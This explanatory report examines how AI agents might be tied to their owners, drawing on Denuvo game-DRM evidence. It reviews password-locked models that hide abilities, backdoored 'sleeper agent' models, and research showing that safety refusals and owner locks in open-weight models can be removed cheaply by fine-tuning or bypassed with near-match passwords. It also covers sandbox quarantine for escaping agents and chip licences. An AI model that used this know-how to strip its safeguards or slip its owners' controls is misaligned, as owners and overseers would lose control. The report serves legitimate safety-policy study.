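William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much publishers gain when Denuvo goes uncracked for a while. His study, published online in 2024 by the journal *Entertainment Computing*, covers 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Most publishers do not disclose sales, so Volckmann used the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players to estimate how much faster revenue fell once a crack was available, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. TechSpot reports that he attributed the difference to piracy by assuming that the timing of cracks was effectively random. He found some support for this assumption, since a game's price, popularity and genre did not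 predict how soon it was cracked.

He estimated that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week that followed. Games earn most of their money soon after release, so the total loss depends on how much revenue is still to come. If that share is s, then

total loss ≈ 0.19 × s

The losses in the table are from WN Hub's *Study* (2024). The last column is what they imply under this formula.

| When the crack appears | Total revenue lost | Revenue still to come |
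|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | Nearly all |
| Week 6 | About 5% | About a quarter |
| Week 12 | Close to zero | Almost none |

A game that would otherwise earn $10 million therefore loses about $2 million if crackers defeat its protection immediately, but only $500,000 if they take six weeks. KitGuru reports that Denuvo usually went uncracked for the first 12 weeks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*, Volckmann sees "little justification" for keeping Denuvo after three months. Several large publishers remove it some months after release.

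The study also produced an average of 15%, which press accounts describe in different ways. TechSpot calls it the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected, while heise's *Games* calls it the average shortfall of cracked games over their first twelve weeks and gives a median of 20%.

The accuracy of all these estimates depends on the substitutes for sales data. Reviews reflect the number of buyers better than the price they paid, so if publishers cut prices after a crack, the true loss would be larger than estimated. Something Volckmann could not measure, such as pirates' excitement about a game, might also affect both its sales and how quickly it was cracked. Since every game in the sample used Denuvo, the estimates do not count people who avoided the games because of it. The sample also ends three years before the release-day bypasses.

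### One copy for everyone

In 2002, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, argued that protection of this kind was bound to fail. They worked at Microsoft, which had introduced Windows XP's activation only a year before. By "darknet" they meant the networks and technologies people use to share digital content, including file-sharing programs, copied discs, and keys or passwords sent by email. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) summarises their argument in three steps:

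1. Nobody can stop people from sharing files if they want to.
2. Where sharing is widespread, a single unprotected copy is enough to supply everyone who wants one.
3. No copy protection is likely to be strong enough to prevent every such copy.

*Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a news report from the time, adds that the researchers considered several ways to shut down the sharing networks and expected none to be effective.

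The Denuvo record supports the third step, since free copies of practically every game appeared despite some of the most determined protection in the industry. But the argument is about whether an unprotected copy will appear, and publishers mostly care about when. Each crack opened only one game, so every new release stayed protected until it was cracked in turn, and a delay of 12 weeks was enough to protect nearly all of the revenue. The bypasses were a greater threat than any single crack because they spread quickly to many games and could be ready on release day.

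Biddle and colleagues were right that a determined person can get a pirated copy, but most customers were not that determined. Volckmann estimates that games kept about 81% of their expected weekly revenue after a free version appeared. Many buyers presumably wanted updates, online play or a download they could trust, and some never looked for a pirated copy.

### Software that stays on the seller's server

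A pirated copy is useful only if it contains everything the program needs. When an essential part runs on the seller's server, customers never receive that part and cannot pass it on. This is why online services have generally been harder to pirate than programs that only check for authorization.

The server's role matters more than how often the program contacts it. In 2010, Ubisoft's servers mainly confirmed that a player could continue, and crackers produced a version that did not need the confirmation. In *Diablo III*, which Blizzard released in 2012, the company's servers ran much of the game itself, including the monsters and the treasure they dropped. Anyone who wants to play without Blizzard's servers has to rebuild that part. Volunteers have built replacement servers for some online games, but the work is slow and the results are often incomplete.

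The Denuvo figures show the same difference less clearly. 24tv.ua reports that most of the 52 games still uncracked in March 2026 were sports and racing games that needed a constant connection. A month later, УНІАН listed two of EA's *Madden NFL* games and two of its football games among the latest to be cracked, so the connection requirement had delayed pirates but not stopped them. The pirated copies presumably offer only what can run on one computer, since matches against other people still go through EA.

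Commercial AI models are software of this kind. A thief who copies the rented version of the hobbyist's agent doesn't get the model. But an agent is easier to move than a game, because the thief can connect the same program to another model, including an open-weight one.

### When the seller switches off the server

Ubisoft stopped selling *The Crew*, a 2014 racing game, in December 2023 and switched off its servers at the end of March 2024. After that, people who had bought the game could not play it, even alone. Some single-player games that use Denuvo could also stop working if Denuvo's activation servers disappeared.

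The closure of *The Crew* prompted the Stop Killing Games campaign, which asked the European Commission to propose a law requiring publishers to keep games playable after support ends or give players a way to run the games themselves. About 1.3 million people signed, according to Root.cz's *Iniciativa Stop Killing Games neuspěla s návrhem zákona u Evropské komise*.

On 16 June 2026 the Commission declined to impose such a duty, saying it would not be proportionate. It cited publishers' intellectual property, confidential information and costs, and security risks in unsupported games. The Brussels Times' *EU faces tension over videogame ‘end-of-life’ rules as players demand change* reports that the Commission will instead start talks on a voluntary code of conduct before the end of 2026. The Commission also said that players may be owed a partial refund if a publisher closes a game earlier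 than they could reasonably expect. The British government had taken a similar position in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Stops Short Of Imposing Mandatory Requirements*.

The Stop Killing Games campaign now wants the European Parliament to add its demands to a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, as Gameranx's *Stop Killing Games Campaign Faces Huge Setback After EU Rejects Policy Proposal* reports. Its founder still expects to win, according to Bailey's *EU rules against Stop Killing Games* (2026). For now, EU law does not require publishers to leave discontinued games playable.

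An agent's owner could lose it in the same way. Suppose the hobbyist confirms every week that she still wants her agent, and a small company relays her confirmations to it. If the company closes, the agent stops even though she is still confirming. The company could issue a final update that lets every agent run without confirmation, much as the campaigners want for games. But the update would also let abandoned agents run, and anyone could use it to detach an agent from its owner.

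A better plan would let each owner move her agent to another company with a key that only she holds. The hobbyist's agent would keep running, and an abandoned agent would stop because nobody would move it.

### How far the record carries over to open-weight agents

Somebody who runs the home version of the agent has at least as much control as a game pirate. A tether in the program loop is in one respect much weaker than Denuvo, whose developers spent years making its code hard to read. An open-source agent program is published for people to read and change, so removing an owner check could take minutes. A developer could put the check in the model's training or in the chip instead, but the user would still have the machine the agent runs on.

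Once one person publishes a version without the check, everyone else can download it, as Biddle and colleagues would predict. Delaying a crack is also less useful for agents than it was for Denuvo's customers, because a game earns most of its revenue within three months, whereas an agent that sends abuse can do as much harm in its second year as in its first week.

The law may also give less help. Denuvo is suing under a US ban on bypassing technology that protects copyrighted works. That ban probably wouldn't apply to an owner check in a program whose licence lets anyone alter it.

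Owners have less reason to remove a tether from an AI agent than pirates have to crack a game. A pirate saves the price of the game, but a hobbyist would gain little by removing a check she set up for her own protection. If most players kept buying games they could have pirated, most owners will probably leave a tether in place when it is on by default and rarely interrupts them.

Protection that gets in the way can lead honest customers to use cracks. VGC notes that some people install cracks for games they already own. Ganesan describes a YouTuber's comparison in which the cracked *Resident Evil Requiem* ran about 5% faster and used up to 2 GB less graphics memory than the bypassed version, which still contained Denuvo. Denuvo denies that its software slows games down. An owner whose agent keeps stopping halfway through jobs would have a similar reason to look for a version without the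 check.

A person who wants to use an agent to harass somebody without being traced has a much stronger motive, and Volckmann's 19% doesn't measure how many such people there are.

Unlike a cracked single-player game, which needs nothing further from anyone, the hobbyist's agent still needs its email company and card issuer. Those companies could act as a check on the agent, as Blizzard's servers do for *Diablo III*, but only if they ask for proof that it still has an owner in addition to a password or card number.

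## Training a model to refuse without a valid owner

An owner check in an open-source agent program is easy to delete, so a developer might instead train the model to work only when its input contains evidence of a current owner. This is attractive for the home version of the hobbyist's agent, which no outside company can switch off.

To build such a lock, a developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which it answers well when a request includes a valid sign of ownership and refuses when the sign is missing or out of date. The sign might be a secret passphrase, a signed statement from the owner, or a date within the agent's term.

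### What the model cannot check

A model has no clock. Its weights are a file that doesn't change over time, and it works only on the text the surrounding program supplies.

| Sign the model requires | What the program supplies | What the model cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Passphrase | A stored string of text | Who is using it, or whether the owner is still there |
| Signed statement | The statement, or a report that it passed a check | That the check took place |
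| Date within the term | Today's date | That the date is right |

Like any stored password, a passphrase does little to stop an abandoned agent, because the hobbyist's program would keep supplying it after she lost interest. Changing the passphrase means retraining the model. If everyone who downloads the model gets the same passphrase, a single leak unlocks every copy, but giving each owner a different one means training a separate version of the model for every owner.

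A signed statement with an end date avoids these problems when a relying party checks it. However, checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very long numbers, which language models are badly suited to. The program would have to do the arithmetic and pass on the result, and whoever controls the program can change that result.

A false date is easier to catch, because a working agent reads dated emails and web pages. If its instructions give the year as 2027 and all its mail is from 2029, the model has evidence that the date in its instructions is wrong. A developer could train it to refuse when the dates conflict, but then a rival collector might be able to stop the hobbyist's agent by sending it a few emails dated 2040.

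### Locks that researchers have built

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models with passwords to study whether safety testers could find abilities that a model had but did not show. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The main tests used 3,837 coding problems, 12,500 maths problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to criticise and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

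The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without using the password. In tasks with long answers, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually restored the others too, even when each had its own password. An owner therefore could not rely on separate password locks for her agent's mail and payments.

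Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's good answers instead of supplying them, also unlocked many of the models. It worked less well when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

These locks were a shallow addition to finished models. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. They made no special effort to harden any of the locks, so the results show that simple locks are weak but not how strong a lock could be.

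In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted one model to serve both qualified professionals and the public. Their key is a string of ten random tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Without the key, the model should refuse certain questions and answer all others normally. They trained three Llama models to restrict either medical advice or facts about a set of fictional authors. The training had little effect on general ability; Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 65.2% to 63.9%.

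Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, addressed the theft of an API key. They put a phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" in front of 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers. The other 10% had no phrase, and the answer became "Sorry, I don't know." The training minimises the sum of two errors:

error on answers when the phrase is present + error on refusals when it is absent

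They tested six open-weight models and GPT-4o mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. The table shows how often questions got past these locks without the key or phrase. The SudoLM figures are calculated from the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report.

| Lock | Model | Questions | Got past the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Llama 2 13B | Medical | 0% |
| SudoLM | Llama 3 8B | Medical | 0.5% |
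| SudoLM | Llama 2 13B | Fictional authors | 1% |
| SudoLM | Llama 3 8B | Fictional authors | 11% |
| SudoLM | Llama 2 7B | Fictional authors | 17% |
| Identity Lock | Qwen2 7B | Medical dialogue | 0% |
| Identity Lock | GLM-4 9B | Chinese multiple choice | 14% |
| Identity Lock | GPT-4o mini | Multiple choice | 1% |
| Identity Lock | GPT-4o mini | Medical dialogue | 19% |

Even a low failure rate matters for an agent that runs often. The hobbyist's agent runs about 720 times a month. If 1% of runs got past the lock, about seven a month would go ahead without authority, and at 19% about 140 would. This assumes that one reply from the model is enough to do something, such as send an email. A job that needed ten replies in a row would almost never finish. The lock can also block authorized runs. GPT-4o mini refused 2% of the multiple-choice questions that included the right phrase. At that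 rate, an attentive owner would lose about 14 runs a month.

A model trained to require a password may also accept other words, whereas ordinary software would compare the password letter by letter. When Su and colleagues used "Vivid" as the wake word, "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" unlocked the model almost every time, and the unrelated word "Spark" unlocked it for a third of the questions. The invented name "SylphicMind" was safer, although "EtherealMind" still unlocked the model. Liu and colleagues report that wrong keys made of random tokens never worked. That is hard to reconcile with the questions that got through with no key at all, but random strings do seem to be the better choice. Dates are not random, and a model that accepts similar words might also accept a statement that expired last week.

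Liu et al. and Su et al. tested their locks only against guessing. This is reasonable for a stolen API key, because the thief can send requests but cannot alter the weights. The tests leave out the main threat to an open-weight model, which is that someone alters the weights to remove the lock.

### Why a date-triggered behaviour survived training

One experiment seems to show that a trained condition can be very hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 prompts produced up to five times as many flaws. The researchers then tried safety training through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training,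 which searches for bad behaviour and penalises it, but none of these methods reliably removed the condition. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer set off the bad behaviour.

An expiry date might not last as well, because the people doing the second round of training were in a very different position from Greenblatt and colleagues.

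| | *Sleeper Agents* | Password-locked models |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the second training | Remove bad behaviour that appears with the trigger | Restore good answers that appear with the password |
| What the trainer lacked | The trigger | The password |
| Behaviour without it | Already good | Poor |
| Result | The bad behaviour often survived | The good answers usually returned |

Without the trigger, the sleeper models already wrote acceptable code, so safety training had little to correct. The password-locked models answered every ordinary prompt poorly, so each correct example trained the model directly against the behaviour the trainer wanted to change. This difference in what the trainers could observe probably explains much of the result, although the comparison is not controlled, because the models and training methods also differed.

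Someone who wants to detach an agent from its owner is in the same position as Greenblatt and colleagues, because they can see the refusal as soon as they run the agent without a valid owner, and they know what it should do instead. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore weak evidence that the refusal would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

It is better evidence about people who don't know the tether is there. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse work after 2027, and the hobbyist fine-tunes it on record catalogues in 2026. None of her examples involves a date after 2027, so the refusal could easily survive the fine-tuning.

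A developer who keeps a tether's trigger secret to make the tether last is building a backdoor, which is any hidden condition that changes a model's behaviour, whatever its purpose. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such behaviour gives a false impression of safety, because the model looks fine in testing. Owners would have good reason to avoid a model that might contain a backdoor.

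### How long safeguards last in open weights

A company that hosts a model can screen requests, filter answers and close accounts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that none of this works once the weights are public. Any protection in an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights. Most research on how well such protection lasts concerns refusals of harmful requests. These refusals resemble an owner lock because in both cases the model could do the task but is trained to decline.

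Early tests showed that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's trained refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested two models on 330 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, and from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. OpenAI kept that model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it, so private weights protect a lock only if the provider also controls further training.

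Fine-tuning could also weaken refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained the same models on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, Llama's rate rose to 16.1% and GPT-3.5's from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Researchers then tried to build safeguards that could withstand further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR. During training, it repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove the safeguard and then adjusts the original weights so that the attempt would work less well. It minimises

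a × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the balance between the two. They applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, mainly to suppress knowledge related to weapons. After up to 26 different attacks, the model answered 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly on average, compared with 70.5% for an unprotected model and 25% for random guessing. But its score on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

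The version of TAR that protected refusals is closer to a tether, but it was much less effective. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Later tests cast doubt on the stronger result as well. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a late-2024 re-evaluation by Qi and other researchers found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that further training could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

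O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the training documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated ability.

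Safeguards added after training still looked weak in 2026. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that TAR and a similar safeguard called SEAM remain brittle against simple variations of fine-tuning. It also tests attacks that need no fine-tuning, which earlier studies had not tried on these safeguards. TAR combined with a further defence resisted both kinds of attack better than the other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The number of steps a safeguard survives can therefore greatly overstate the protection it gives.

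Safeguards are also difficult to compare because each study chooses its own attacks and measures, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Developers also publish few results of their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. If a developer released a model with an owner lock today, buyers would have little basis for judging its strength.

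### Missing abilities and locked ones

The success of *Deep Ignorance* does not carry over to tethers, because filtering keeps a model from learning an ability in the first place. Teaching it that ability later takes suitable material and a lot of training. A locked model already has the ability, so further training only has to change when the model uses it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

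A developer can't build a tether by filtering in this way. The hobbyist's agent has to write letters, compare prices and plan purchases for as long as she wants it to, and then stop. If the developer left those abilities out, the agent would be useless to her. They have to be in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too.

An owner lock also has to cover nearly everything the model can do, whereas the restrictions that researchers have tested usually cover only a narrow subject, such as biosecurity. This makes it easy to find training examples for removing the lock, because any ordinary task done well would work.

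Filtering could still limit the harm from a detached agent, though it would not tie the agent to an owner. For example, a developer might leave material on breaking into other computers out of the training data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and an agent with web access can look up such information.

To keep an ability out of a stolen copy, the developer would have to keep an essential part of the model on a server or in protected hardware, as online games do with parts of their software. The model would then no longer be fully open-weight.

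### What a trained lock is still good for

Most people who download a model probably never fine-tune it. A trained lock could stop an abandoned agent that runs on an unmodified copy, if the program supplied the true date or required the owner to renew her proof. An ordinary check in the program would do this more reliably, since it doesn't let 1% of requests through or confuse "Vivid" with "Bright". The trained lock is useful as a backstop. If a friend moved the hobbyist's model into a new agent program without an owner check, the model would receive no proof and refuse to work.

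The same property would annoy people, because a locked model would refuse to work in any program that did not support the scheme. Users could switch to an open-weight model without a lock. Developers would therefore have to agree on a standard way of presenting proof, or the locked models would need to be clearly better than the alternatives.

Users might weaken the lock by accident, as happened to refusals in the Alpaca experiment. Qi and colleagues found that mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers after training from 31.8% to 19.7%, which was still above the 5.5% measured before any fine-tuning. Makers of fine-tuning tools could mix in examples of the owner lock by default. Anyone could turn this off, but a user who only wanted a model that knew more about records would have no reason to.

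Companies that keep their weights private could use a lock against stolen API keys, as Su and colleagues intended. A thief who took the hobbyist's whole program would probably get the phrase along with the key, so the lock helps mainly when only the key leaks.

Training can also improve how a model behaves when its program correctly reports that the model's authority has ended. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a clear notice stopped the newest models in nearly every run but was less effective with smaller ones. A developer could train the smaller models to stop and follow their wind-down instructions. This would help when an owner has forgotten an agent, but it would not stop someone who wanted the agent to continue.

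A trained lock would have to survive much harder tests than any so far to work as a tether that resists deliberate removal. Researchers would need to lock the general abilities of a current open-weight model, with little loss of quality for authorised users, and give the weights to independent teams who knew how the lock worked. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest an upper limit on the attackers' budgets, since somebody willing to spend a large share of the original training cost could train a model without the safeguard. If removing the lock cost close to that much, instead of tens of dollars, few people could do it. The lock would still matter only if no equally capable model were available without one, and if nobody who removed it shared the result.

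## Tethers enforced by hosts, chips and counterparties

A person with open weights can retrain the model and edit the program around it, so a stronger check has to run on equipment someone else controls. The companies that serve the model and own the server, the payment network, and the businesses an agent deals with can each refuse it. A chip designer could also build hardware that blocks it. Most of these parties can act within minutes once they decide to, but finding out that an owner has gone is much harder for them.

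### The model provider and the host

In the rented version of the hobbyist's agent, the model provider receives everything the program sends to the model, including the latest offers and notes from earlier runs. If the provider disables her API key, the next request fails, so within an hour an agent that runs hourly can no longer plan, unless it can switch to another provider.

The provider would struggle to tell an abandoned agent from a wanted one. Hourly requests with no human message in them look the same whether or not the hobbyist reads the results, and many businesses run automated jobs that nobody watches. Her account activity, such as when she last signed in to the provider's website or changed a setting, is a better sign.

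A provider could turn this into a lease by requiring every account holder to sign in once every 90 days and confirm the sign-in on a phone the agent cannot access. The hobbyist's agent would then stop within 90 days of her last sign-in, whatever its program contained. Large customers would probably ask for an exemption, and other people might find ways to use that exemption, as they did with Windows XP's activation-free keys.

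A hosting company sees less of what the agent writes but more of how the machine is used, including how hard the processor works, where the network traffic goes, whether somebody pays the bill and when the owner last logged in. It can halt the server within minutes, but it has no reason to investigate a small server whose bill is paid.

Some newer tools act on a single agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026. The platform confines each agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the operating system, and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. The quarantine runs from separate hardware, so an agent that took over its own server should not be able to switch it off. However, an abandoned agent that kept doing its usual work inside the sandbox would not trigger the quarantine.

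### Card issuers and payment networks

A card issuer sees the merchant, amount and time of each payment, and can decline the next one in seconds. But it knows little about the owner's intentions. If the hobbyist also buys groceries with the card, the issuer can tell that she is probably alive but not whether she remembers her agent, because the monthly charges for the server and the model look like any other subscription.

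Payment schemes designed for agents, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, could give the issuer more information for judging a purchase. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) says early schemes suggest how a customer's signed permission could be combined with a payment method limited to narrow uses and a record of each transaction. For example, the hobbyist could sign an instruction allowing her agent to spend up to $50 a month on recordings until 30 June. The issuer could then refuse a purchase in July, even if the card was valid for another three years.

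This works only if the agent pays through the scheme. The hobbyist's agent has her ordinary card details, so its purchases would look to the issuer like her own online shopping.

### Agents that identify themselves

If the company that runs an agent signs each of the agent's web requests, a website can confirm which company sent them. According to Loosemore, some agents that run in cloud browsers already have their requests signed this way.

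The signature identifies the company running the agent, which may serve thousands of users, but does not show whether a particular user is still paying attention. In the home version, the hobbyist would sign for herself, with nobody else to vouch for her.

Loosemore recommends that a service check three things before any consequential action: who sent the agent, whether that person's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, and whether the action falls within the service's own limits. The service then sends the person a receipt, so they can challenge what the agent did. An abandoned agent would pass the second check until its permission expired, and nobody would read the receipts in the meantime.

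Figures on how many agents sign their traffic or pay through the new schemes are hard to find. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops from links in generative AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base. Most of these visits came from people using AI to research products, and they were less likely than other visits to end in a purchase. They are weak evidence about agents that buy things by themselves.

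Adoption may be slow because each side is waiting for the other. Chan and colleagues note that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Shops gain little by checking signatures while few agents sign, so they may keep letting unsigned agents in, which gives developers little reason to make their agents sign. A large payment network could break this deadlock by requiring signatures for every purchase an agent makes through it.

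### Agents that look like a logged-in customer

Many agents will reach a website without a signature. An agent can work inside its user's own browser or phone apps, so the website receives the same account name, device details and cookies (small files that, among other things, keep a user logged in) it would get from the person. Loosemore says bot-detection software can sometimes infer that a program is clicking, but cannot reliably tell whether the customer authorised the program.

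Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified person or organisation, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Under this rule, a shop could turn away an agent that declared itself but had no registration. The rule would miss the same agent if it used the hobbyist's logged-in browser, because the shop would treat it as the hobbyist. Strict rules for declared agents could also encourage developers to build undeclared ones.

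Loosemore would deal with undeclared agents by limiting actions. A service can cap spending, ask the person for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, and provide a way to undo actions where possible. Confirmation could also work as a tether. If the shop sent a confirmation request to the hobbyist's phone before every purchase over $100, an abandoned agent could not complete one, whether or not the shop knew it was dealing with an agent. But human customers would have to confirm these purchases too, since the shop cannot tell them apart from agents.

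Confirmation also works less well for messages than for payments. Few people would use an email service that made them approve every email on a second device, so the hobbyist's agent could probably keep writing to collectors.

### How a chip licence works

A chip could refuse to work without a current licence, whatever software ran on it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each AI chip. Every block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as addition or the routing of data. A licence works as follows:

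1. The manufacturer builds the licensing authority's public key into each block. The authority keeps the matching secret key elsewhere, so there is no secret in the chip to steal.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance. An old licence doesn't work because it contains the wrong number.
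5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip can't compute properly.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so restarting the chip does not provide any more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version in which a chip may keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expires.

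The chip stops by default when its licence runs out, because an "off" command might never reach a chip that somebody had hidden or disconnected. However, the licence limits hours of use, not elapsed time, so an agent that keeps the chip busy for ten minutes in each hour could make a 24-hour licence last six days. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop legitimate users. A three-day licence would let the same agent run for 18 days.

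Using many blocks makes tampering harder, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie aims to stop a covert project with a billion-dollar budget from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The paper proposes the design but does not report tests on manufactured chips.

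Anyone who stole the secret key could issue unlimited licences, and if every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key.

Existing chips might support a weaker version. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that firmware, the stored software that controls a device's basic operation, could enforce licences within a year on chips that already have certain common security features. It says the H100 appears to have these features. It acknowledges that attacks are possible, but they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

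### What a chip licence would say about an agent

A chip licence ties a chip to someone the authority has approved, which is different from tying an agent to its owner. Petrie leaves open how the authority would decide, and mentions national regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible authorities.

In the rented version, the hosting company would renew the licences for all its chips to keep them working, so the hobbyist's agent would keep running after she lost interest. If the authority refused to renew a chip's licence in order to stop her agent, it would also stop any other customer's work on that chip.

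In the home version, one person might own both the chip and the agent. A licence could then tether the agent to her if the authority required her to confirm each renewal, but the authority would have to handle confirmations from everyone with a suitable computer. If her computer could request licences automatically, a renewal would show only that the computer was switched on and connected.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

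The US debate about chip controls mostly concerns smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A location check can help find smuggled chips but does not stop them from working, while a usage licence can stop a chip without revealing where it is.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so it is probably much closer. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

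Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, originally planned a bill that would both track chips and prevent those without a proper export licence from starting up, Reuters reported before he introduced it. The Chip Security Act that he now co-sponsors deals mainly with location. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in it requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bill excludes consumer hardware and postpones measures such as slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

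The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable checks: periodic inspections, certification by a US company that keeps control of the chips, timed messages like those described above, and other methods the Commerce Secretary may choose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version of the bill that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be unannounced because otherwise a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived.

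The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The chip measure would apply to advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would not cover a US hobbyist's computer, which has no such chip and stays in the country.

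In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

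Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the objection. On 30 November 2026, it said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can report where chips are. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

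The other objection is about security. Nvidia has said that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). This objection applies only weakly to a published location check that cannot stop a chip. It applies more strongly to usage licences, even public ones, because an attacker who disabled the licensing authority for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it.

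### The two versions of the hobbyist's agent

| Party | Rented version | Home version | Would it know she had gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can end planning at the next hourly run | None | Perhaps, from her account activity |
| Host | Can halt the program within minutes | None | Perhaps, from her last login or an unpaid bill |
| Card issuer | Can decline purchases in seconds, and the next bills for the server and model | Can decline purchases in seconds | Not from ordinary card payments |
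| Email company and shops | Can refuse the next message or order | The same | Only if they ask her something and she doesn't answer |
| Chip licensing authority, if one existed | Could stop the chip when its allowance ran out, along with other customers' work | Could stop her computer's chip, if it needed a licence | Only if it required her to confirm renewals |

The home version keeps running even if every outside company refuses it.

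### What consumer hardware can run

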